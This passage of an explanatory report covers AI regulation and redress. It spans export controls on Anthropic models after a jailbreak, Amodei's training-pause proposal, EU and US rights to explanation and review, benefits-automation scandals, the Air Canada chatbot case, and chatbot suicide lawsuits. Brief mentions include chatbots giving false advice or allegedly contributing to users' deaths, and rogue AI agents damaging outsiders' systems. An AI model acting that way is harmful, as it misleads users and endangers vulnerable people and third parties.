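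The Commerce Department used export controls, which keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access, and the company disabled both models entirely (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). It presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they now need such checks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's notice, quoted in Willison (2026). Customers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak therefore lost access for more than two weeks.

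A government that can act this quickly may prevent serious harm, but the process was improvised. Amazon took its concerns to the treasury secretary, who happened to be involved in banks' plans to use Mythos. Axios noted that the United States had not settled who should make such a decision or what evidence should trigger it. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants a technically capable agency to assess each company's strongest models regularly, perhaps every quarter. She argues that checks tied to a launch come under commercial pressure to finish quickly.

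Courts can correct a government that misuses its powers, though not immediately. In August 2026 a federal court in California permanently blocked the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a national security risk, along with orders that barred federal agencies and defence contractors from dealing with the company. Techdirt reports that the court found the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process before acting.

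### Amodei's proposal to block dangerous training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to give such decisions a regular legal basis. In early June, two days before the order against his company's models, he called for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November.

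The essay outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can help build better AI, and controls on the overall pace of development. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check advanced models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They could then block a training run inside a company as well as a public release. Parekh (2026) says in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that this comes close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no harm was imminent.

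Amodei also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. Parekh notes that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Amodei opposes a general halt to AI development and wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

The argument for letting authorities intervene during training is that harm can start before a system is released, as the Hugging Face breach showed. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market.

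David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many small companies that customise models can't. If the required tests cost $5 million, for example, they would use 0.05% of a company's annual revenue of $10 billion, but 25% of an annual revenue of $20 million.

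The strength of this objection depends on whom the law covers. Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, which should exempt most small custom models. But a company may have to pay for tests to show that its model falls below such a threshold, whereas calculating how much computing power it used costs almost nothing. Cheap screening tests, or an exemption for minor changes to a model that has already passed, would answer much of Sacks's complaint. A complete exemption for small companies would be riskier because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, people can download and customise smaller models in ways that leave few safeguards.

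It is fair to suspect self-interest when an AI company calls for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's essay in September, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but questions whether the industry should police itself. A law enforced by an independent agency would partly address that concern, and the agency could block Anthropic's training runs too.

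Political misuse may be a greater danger. A court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, and the same government would gain the power to stop any American laboratory's research. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would make abuse harder, but the agency would still have to predict what a model will be able to do once trained. It could test partly trained versions at set points and stop the run if one crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Its inspectors would need access to the laboratory during training to do this.

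## What can a person harmed by an AI system demand?

An authority can order the benefits system to stop, but Marta has to make a claim herself to get her money back. A full claim has six steps: learn that AI was involved, get the reasons, contest the outcome, reach a human who can change it, have the record corrected and obtain compensation. People drop out at every step. If seven in ten of those who reached each step completed it, about 12% would complete all six (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

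The rights that help come from several laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's data protection law.

| Law | What a person can demand | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human review of a serious decision that a machine made alone | In force; changes under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | That an authority take note of a complaint | Applies since August 2026 |
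| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a high-risk system's part in a decision | Unclear until December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data | For products put on the market from 9 December 2026; some countries are late |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Easier proof in claims based on fault | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The main reasons for a refusal of credit | In force |
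| Colorado SB 26-189 | An explanation, correction and human review | From 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| US Take It Down Act | Removal of an intimate image within 48 hours | In force |

### Learning that AI was involved

Marta's letter says only that her payment has stopped. Under the GDPR, an organisation that leaves a serious decision to a machine has to say so, but it can do this in a privacy notice that few people read. Marta can also ask the office, which normally has a month to reply, but she would only think of asking if she already suspected that software had made the decision.

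Article 26(11) of the AI Act would help her more. It requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when such a system makes or helps to make a decision about them. But Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* records that this part of the Act was postponed, and for benefits it will apply only from 2 December 2027. A separate duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine has applied since August 2026, but it doesn't help Marta because she never talked to a chatbot.

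### Getting the reasons

The usual problem is that the reasons given are too vague. If the office's reason is "undeclared income", Marta can't answer it unless the office also tells her that it counted two sets of wages, one under her maiden name.

EU law already entitles people to an explanation of some automated decisions. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her data the check had used and how. Giving her a formula wouldn't be enough. If the company claims that the information includes trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must examine it and decide how much she may know.

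Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR's right, it also covers decisions that a human made with a system's help. It is unclear whether anyone can use it yet. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's dates, postpones only three sections on high-risk systems. Article 86 isn't in any of them, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. The office could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and no court has ruled on this.

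US credit law is older and more specific. A lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the main reasons or offer to supply them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low, but it doesn't have to mention software or explain why a factor counted against the applicant. If the lender used a credit report, a second law requires it to name the company that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors.

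Colorado is about to extend similar rights to other decisions, though with fewer protections than it first planned. Its 2024 law would have required companies to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and in May the state replaced the law with one that has no such duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions, such as those about jobs or education. Particle News' *Colorado narrows its AI law and replaces 2024 rules* reports that a deployer must give notice before using such a tool, explain an unfavourable decision in plain language within 30 days and keep records for three years. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright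 Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### Advice on how to get a different answer

One way to explain a decision is to tell people what would have changed it. The Court of Justice said in the Austrian case that this could be enough. Machine-learning researchers call the idea "algorithmic recourse". In 2019, Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu defined recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering things within their control. Researchers usually look for the smallest change that would work. Recourse in this sense is much narrower than in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't let anyone challenge the decision.

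Suppose a lender calculates

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

with both amounts in units of €10,000, and approves anyone who scores at least 4. An applicant earns €30,000 and owes €10,000, so her score is 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3. She needs one more point. She can get it by earning €5,000 more (2 × 0.5 = 1) or by owing about €3,300 less (3 × 0.33 ≈ 1).

Paying off debt is the smaller change in euros, but it may be harder if she has no savings. The two amounts can also depend on each other. If she has to borrow €2,000 for a car to reach a better-paid job, her debt rises to 1.2, and she needs to earn €8,000 more instead of €5,000. The lender might also raise its threshold while she is still working towards the old one.

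With those limits, the advice is useful to an applicant whom the lender assessed correctly. But suppose the debt belongs to another woman with the same name, and the applicant owes nothing. Her true score is 6, and the lender should have approved her. The advice would still be to earn €5,000 more or pay off €3,300 that she doesn't owe. She needs the lender to correct the record, reconsider her application and compensate her for any loss, such as the higher interest on a loan she took elsewhere.

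In the benefits case, the method would identify giving up one of her two jobs as the smallest change that would have kept Marta's payments going, but she has only one job. The method can't detect such an error because it takes the data and the formula as given. It would be just as unhelpful if the data were right but the formula were unlawful, for example because it deducted points for her nationality.

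An explanation of this kind can still help an applicant work out what to dispute, for example if the lender tells her that it counted a debt of €10,000. A lender should therefore show applicants the data it used before suggesting how to improve their scores.

### Reaching someone who can change the outcome

Article 22 of the GDPR bans fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human review, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. The benefits office would probably rely on such a law, so Marta's rights would depend partly on national law.

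An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally makes the final decision. European data protection authorities also say that human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result.

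Article 22 may soon change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of a set of changes to the GDPR. The digital rights group EDRi objected that the article would no longer be a ban with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026). Governments largely agreed, and the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise text from April, kept the ban. But it proposed a looser reading of "necessary for a contract", under which a bank could use the exception even if its staff could assess the application themselves.

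The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, and the European Parliament expects to have its own in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Talks between the two can't start before then, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so Marta can still rely on the old text.

A person harmed by an AI system can also complain to a regulator, but the AI Act's complaint procedure is weak. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority has to take the complaint into account in its work, but it doesn't have to resolve the complainant's case. The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights. A data protection authority must investigate a complaint as far as is appropriate and report back, and the complainant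 can go to court if the authority doesn't reply within three months.

### Do human reviewers just approve what the machine says?

Many critics argue that human review is an empty right because reviewers defer to the machine, and some experiments support them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. All the radiologists did well when the suggestion was correct, but their accuracy fell sharply when it wasn't.

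| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 45% |

Even the most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the planted errors. A caseworker with no special training who checks a fluent summary of a person's wages would probably do no better.

Other studies are more encouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, in which people made decisions about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, had the same result, although a recent scandal over automated benefit checks may have made them warier than usual. These findings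 don't show that people catch errors, because people may defer too much to human experts as well.

There is also evidence from real work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect see a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff could compare the score with the caller's account and other records.

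What the reviewer can see probably matters more than whether a human is present. A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where the people were better than the AI. A reviewer who sees only the machine's summary and recommendation has little chance of being better than it. Seeing Marta's payslips as well would give the reviewer that chance, because both wage entries have the same employer and amount.

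None of these studies tested an appeal, in which the affected person brings new evidence and a reason to think the decision is wrong. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against routine sign-off of every case than against review on request. They also suggest ways to improve both kinds of review. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that participants relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to make their own decision first or wait for the advice. Participants disliked the designs that helped most, so staff who could choose a design would probably pick a less effective one.

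An organisation can check whether its reviewers are just approving the machine's output. Suppose a benefits office thoroughly investigates a random sample of the cases its system flags and finds that 10% were flagged wrongly, while its reviewers overturn only 1% of the flags. The reviewers are catching at most a tenth of the errors. A low overturn rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are missing errors, because the system may be nearly always right.

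### Correcting records and removing images

Winning an appeal may restore Marta's payments without removing the fraud mark from her file. The GDPR lets her demand that the office correct inaccurate data. The office must then tell everyone it sent the data to about the correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This notification tends to fail when copies have spread further than the office knows. If the tax authority has opened an investigation because of the mark, the correction won't necessarily end it.

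Corrections also fail when the checker relies on the source of the error. In the United States, a credit reporting company usually has 30 days to investigate a disputed entry. It typically asks the lender that supplied the data, which will confirm the error if it looks at the same faulty file.

For intimate images, fast removal matters more than an accurate record, because more people can copy an image the longer it stays online. The US Take It Down Act covers real photographs and ones made or altered by AI. The person shown can send the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states that they didn't consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the law covers sites and apps that host users' content, and a platform can be fined $53,088 for each violation.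 The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the law on 19 May 2026.

This right avoids most of the six steps. The victim doesn't have to find out which AI system made the image, prove that it is fake or persuade anyone that it did harm. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) also suggests that platforms give each request a number and send updates. If a platform ignores a request, the person who made it can complain on a website the agency has set up (FTC, 2026).

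But the victim must first find the image and write to every platform that hosts it, and a slightly cropped copy may need a new request. The law gives her no right to sue a platform that misses the deadline. It also offers no appeal to someone whose lawful picture a platform removes by mistake. Platforms will probably remove too much, because they face a large fine for leaving an image up and none for taking it down in good faith.

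The EU has instead banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban, which is part of the AI Act, took effect on 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It may prevent some images, but a person whose picture is already online still needs somebody to remove it.

### Compensation for a defective product

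The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes developers liable for harm from defective software, including AI, whether or not they were careless. Until now, someone hurt by faulty software might first have had to argue that it was a product. The directive covers destroyed personal data, and Inside Privacy also lists psychological harm and property damage of any amount among the covered losses. Under the old rules, a claimant couldn't recover the first €500 of property damage.

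Proving a defect in an AI system is hard because the developer has most of the evidence. The directive deals with this in several stages. Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an app that recommends insulin doses. After an update, it recommends far too much insulin and she ends up in hospital.

1. She gives the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as screenshots and her hospital record.
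2. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, while protecting trade secrets.
3. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the app was defective. It does the same if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
4. If she gets the evidence but the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.
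5. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The developer also can't avoid liability by arguing that the fault arose after the sale, because it controlled the update. Failing to supply a necessary security update can make it liable too, as Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung*. People whose injuries take years to appear have a longer deadline for claiming, according to HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*.

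A chatbot would be a harder case than the insulin app. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so a developer might argue that a harmful reply is more like a bad paragraph in a book than a faulty machine. The stronger argument is probably that software that produces such replies is defective, but courts haven't decided yet.

The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. It isn't clear whether that includes a chatbot launched in 2024 that its developer changes every month. A substantial update may count as a new product, but then lawyers would have to argue over which updates are substantial.

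Many EU members are also behind in writing the directive into national law, which they must do by 9 December. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third had published draft bills by June. Januschewsky found on 4 December that Austria's bill hadn't reached parliament. If the woman in the example lived in Austria, she generally couldn't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law as consistently with the directive as possible, and she might be able to sue the state for losses that the delay caused.

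### Losses the directive doesn't cover

The directive wouldn't help Marta, because she lost only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but not for money the agent loses. It cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes them. The directive doesn't cover discrimination either, so a job applicant rejected by biased software would need another law.

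Marta's best claim for compensation is probably under the GDPR, which covers financial loss and distress caused by a breach of its rules. Keeping inaccurate data about her could be such a breach. She would have to prove her loss and could start with the landlord's late fee.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with claims that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It covered fault-based claims under national law. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The rejected job applicant would still have had to show that the employer or developer broke a duty, but not exactly how the breach led to the rejection.

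The Commission withdrew the proposed AI liability directive in 2025 to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about bringing it back. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the Act sets duties and fines and does not provide compensation for the person harmed. A stronger argument against the directive is that national courts already hear claims based on fault, and another layer of rules would cost small developers more than large ones.

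Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens also wants liability to cover testing and development. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed compensation for its breach under the Product Liability Directive, because the directive covers only people harmed by products already on the market. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate about harm done before commercial release. Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks unaided.

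### What a good complaints process looks like

Few people will go to court to enforce these rights over one month's rent, so most people will depend on the deployer's own complaints process, which has to be easy to enter. Marta should be able to complain by phone or letter, without an account, without knowing that software was involved and without naming a law. If she is ill or doesn't speak the language, someone else should be able to complain for her.

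The process also needs deadlines that fit the harm. The Take It Down Act sets a 48-hour deadline because images spread quickly. A month is reasonable for answering a question about personal data but far too long for someone with rent due in a few days.

When a proper review can't be that fast, the person needs interim relief, meaning protection until the decision. The office could keep paying Marta while it checks her claim. If it finds that she hid a job, it can recover some or all of the overpayment. But if she loses her flat because the payments stopped, paying her later won't get it back. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, when it ruled that officials must offer a hearing before they cut off welfare payments. Six years later it declined to extend this requirement to disability benefits, partly because it thought recipients were less likely to be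 destitute.

The reviewer should be independent of whoever made the first decision, and should be able to reverse it without permission from the manager who bought the system. An outside body, such as an ombudsman, can hear cases that the office gets wrong twice. An outsider knows less about the system and will take longer to learn how it works, but the office can reduce that delay by sending the reviewer the complete log with the file.

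Finally, the office should add complaints to its incident records. Suppose the matching fault stops 30 people's payments and three of them complain. Three caseworkers may each correct one file without looking further. If the complaint form records the system's version and the cause of the error, the office can see that all three cases involve double-filed wages and search for the other 27 people.

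## Do people harmed by AI systems get redress in practice?

When an automated system wrongly takes money from thousands of people, they usually wait years to get it back, and many receive nothing for the other harm the system caused. This happened in large benefits scandals in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands. In a much smaller case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a passenger misled by a chatbot won his claim in 15 months.

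| | MiDAS, Michigan | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | Up to about 40,000 | About 433,000 | About 42,000 recognised parents | 1 |
| Error | Treated missing or mismatched answers as fraud | Assumed people earned the same amount every fortnight | Used nationality to help choose whom to check; officials then reclaimed whole allowances over small mistakes | Gave the wrong rule on refunds |
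| First known warning | From an agency lawyer, date unclear | November 2014, before launch | By March 2017 | November 2022 |
| When it stopped | August 2015 | November 2019 | 2019–2020 | Not known |
| When payment came | Refunds by 2017, settlement in 2024 | Refunds mostly in 2020, settlements in 2022 and from late 2026 | Mostly 2021–2025 | After the ruling in February 2024 |
| Amount | $20.8 million in refunds, $20 million settlement | A$751 million in refunds, settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million | More than €1.7 billion | C$812 |
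| Who was left out | People whose money the state first seized before 9 March 2015, and people who didn't claim | People whose debts rested on their own payslips, and people who didn't register | Rejected applicants; some parents still await payment for further losses | Any other passengers given the same advice |

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. A lawyer interviewed by Michigan Public (2015) said that it compared claimants' answers with their employers' and, if they differed, treated any fraud as the claimant's. Claimants then had to fill in a questionnaire. Failing to return it, or choosing certain multiple-choice answers, led to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).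 The penalty was four times the disputed sum, so a $1,000 overpayment became a $5,000 debt before interest.

Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that a later review found 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS made alone were wrong. So were 44% of another 22,589 findings in which staff took some part, for a total of about 44,000 false findings. Staff involvement may not explain the lower error rate, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

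Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, doesn't establish exactly when he first gave that advice. The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and that November the US labour department concluded that the automatic findings had broken federal rules.

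Grant Bauserman's case shows that an appeal did not always stop Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency from collecting money before the dispute was resolved. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had done nothing wrong, and it later returned his money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

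In 2017 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency announced $20.8 million in refunds. *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that these covered penalties and interest but not late fees or court charges. Some people had lost far more. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes repossessed cars, foreclosed homes and bankruptcies.

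Bauserman and others sued for those losses in 2015. The state argued that they had sued too late, and in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people had only six months to sue from the first seizure of their money. This excluded everyone who first lost money in the system's first 17 months. The number of eligible people fell from about 40,000 to 8,205, and only 3,206 of them filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). After legal fees and other costs, they shared $13.2 million, or about $4,100 each.

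The result was good for those 3,206 people, because each was due more than the state had taken. But they were only about 8% of the people affected, and Bridge Michigan notes that the case had lasted nearly nine years.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's annual income across every fortnight of the year to work out whether they had been overpaid benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Robodebt would divide her annual income of A$13,000 by 26 and count her as earning A$500 every fortnight. It would then calculate that she had under-reported her income while on benefits and owed money back. She could disprove this with payslips, but some of the supposed debts dated back to 2010. AIhub (2023) points out that harms from such a simple method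 were entirely predictable.

In November 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way didn't comply with the law, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019.

The government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The court approved a first settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds. Settlement payments averaged less than A$300 because they mainly replaced interest on the money people had lost. About 202,000 class action members received nothing because the government had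 calculated their debts from payslips and other records they had supplied.

In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then obtained evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and they used it to challenge the first settlement. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the first settlement. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had repaid a false debt. People could instead ask for an individual assessment, with caps of A$20,000 for distress caused by financial loss and A$50,000 for personal injury.

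The court approved the robodebt settlement in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the administrator expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying people with individual assessments in mid-2028. Someone who became ill over a debt notice in 2016 could wait 12 years for payment. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 of the estimated 450,000 people affected had registered.

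Compensation can also reduce a person's benefits if officials count it as income. To prevent this, the government is exempting Robodebt compensation from income tests and tax, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Only the Dutch scandal involved machine learning. The tax administration used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones. Until 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Investigators also used other methods to find many of the parents they pursued.

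Officials then applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could cost a parent the whole allowance. For example, a parent who couldn't prove she had paid €200 of her own childcare costs might have to repay €10,000. Officials used the model to help choose whom to investigate, but the debts came from their decisions and from rules that a more accurate model would not have changed.

In March 2017 one of the tax administration's lawyers advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. The national ombudsman recommended compensation that August. The country's highest administrative court abandoned the strict interpretation in October 2019, and the tax administration stopped using the model in 2020. In December 2020 the government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000, and it resigned over the scandal a few weeks later.

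By the end of 2025 officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for compensation, according to a document published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. About 60% of recognised parents received €30,000 and the rest received more, and the average was €40,400. The total was more than €1.7 billion, according to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. The total and the average imply about 42,000 recognised parents.

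Dutch parents therefore received far more on average than people in Michigan or Australia, though many had lost more. Some are still claiming for further losses. In 2025 a commission advised the government to replace the procedures for these claims with two simpler routes and standard amounts, and the government did so.

### A small claim against an airline

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site said, correctly, that he had to apply before travelling. Air Canada refused to refund the difference and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

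In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online, rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. He had a screenshot of the advice, the price of his ticket established his loss, and the airline could pay. He didn't need to show how the chatbot worked. The case was quick and cheap because it dealt with only one person, which also meant that nobody else received compensation.

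### Families' lawsuits over chatbots

Cases involving deaths are much harder. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, and Google, which had invested in the company. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had taken his own life after using the app for months. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence and unfair business practices, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution.

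Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle a lawsuit linked to a teenager's suicide. The court dismissed the suit but gave both sides 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The amounts are secret, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings.

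A settlement spares a family a trial and years of appeals, but it gives other families no ruling to rely on and no indication of what their claims might be worth.

OpenAI was not part of those settlements. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued the company over his death. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over deaths. OpenAI denied causing Raine's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

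### What happens when the company is bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after the settlements. It blamed high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). It had more than $50 million of debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). In December the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform ("Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction"). The court still had to approve the sale.

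A US bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Families seeking compensation must file a claim by the court's deadline. They normally rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, alongside suppliers and other ordinary creditors. A buyer can usually take over the business without its old liabilities.

Suppose $24 million of the sale price remains after those first payments, and ordinary creditors and families together have valid claims worth $80 million. Each would receive 30% of their claim, so a family with a $1 million claim would get $300,000. Liability insurance could add to that if the company had it.

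Families who settled in January may be able to keep the money if Character Technologies paid them promptly, because a bankruptcy court can usually reverse ordinary payments only from the 90 days before the filing. Any unpaid part of a settlement would probably become another claim in the bankruptcy. Families who haven't settled may still be able to sue Google or the company's founders, because the US Supreme Court ruled in the Purdue Pharma case in 2024 that a bankruptcy plan can't cancel claims against people or companies other than the bankrupt one without the claimants' consent. But the families would have to prove that those defendants were themselves responsible.

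State attorneys general have asked for any sale to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, and have reserved the right to object (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Such conditions could protect future users but wouldn't add money for people already harmed.

### Who pays when an agent harms an outsider?

A company whose systems are damaged by another firm's AI agent usually has no contract with the agent's developer and may not know who the developer is. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the federal guidance on control incidents for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance advises companies to coordinate with affected parties, but none of its headings mentions compensation.

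The agencies can't give anyone a right to damages through voluntary technical guidance, but victims have few good alternatives. In October the White House demanded that companies repair such harm, but victims can't enforce that demand.

A victim can sue for negligence, but US courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses when the victim has no contract with the defendant. The federal anti-hacking law lets a company sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year. But the law requires intentional access, and a developer could argue that it never intended its agent to break in.

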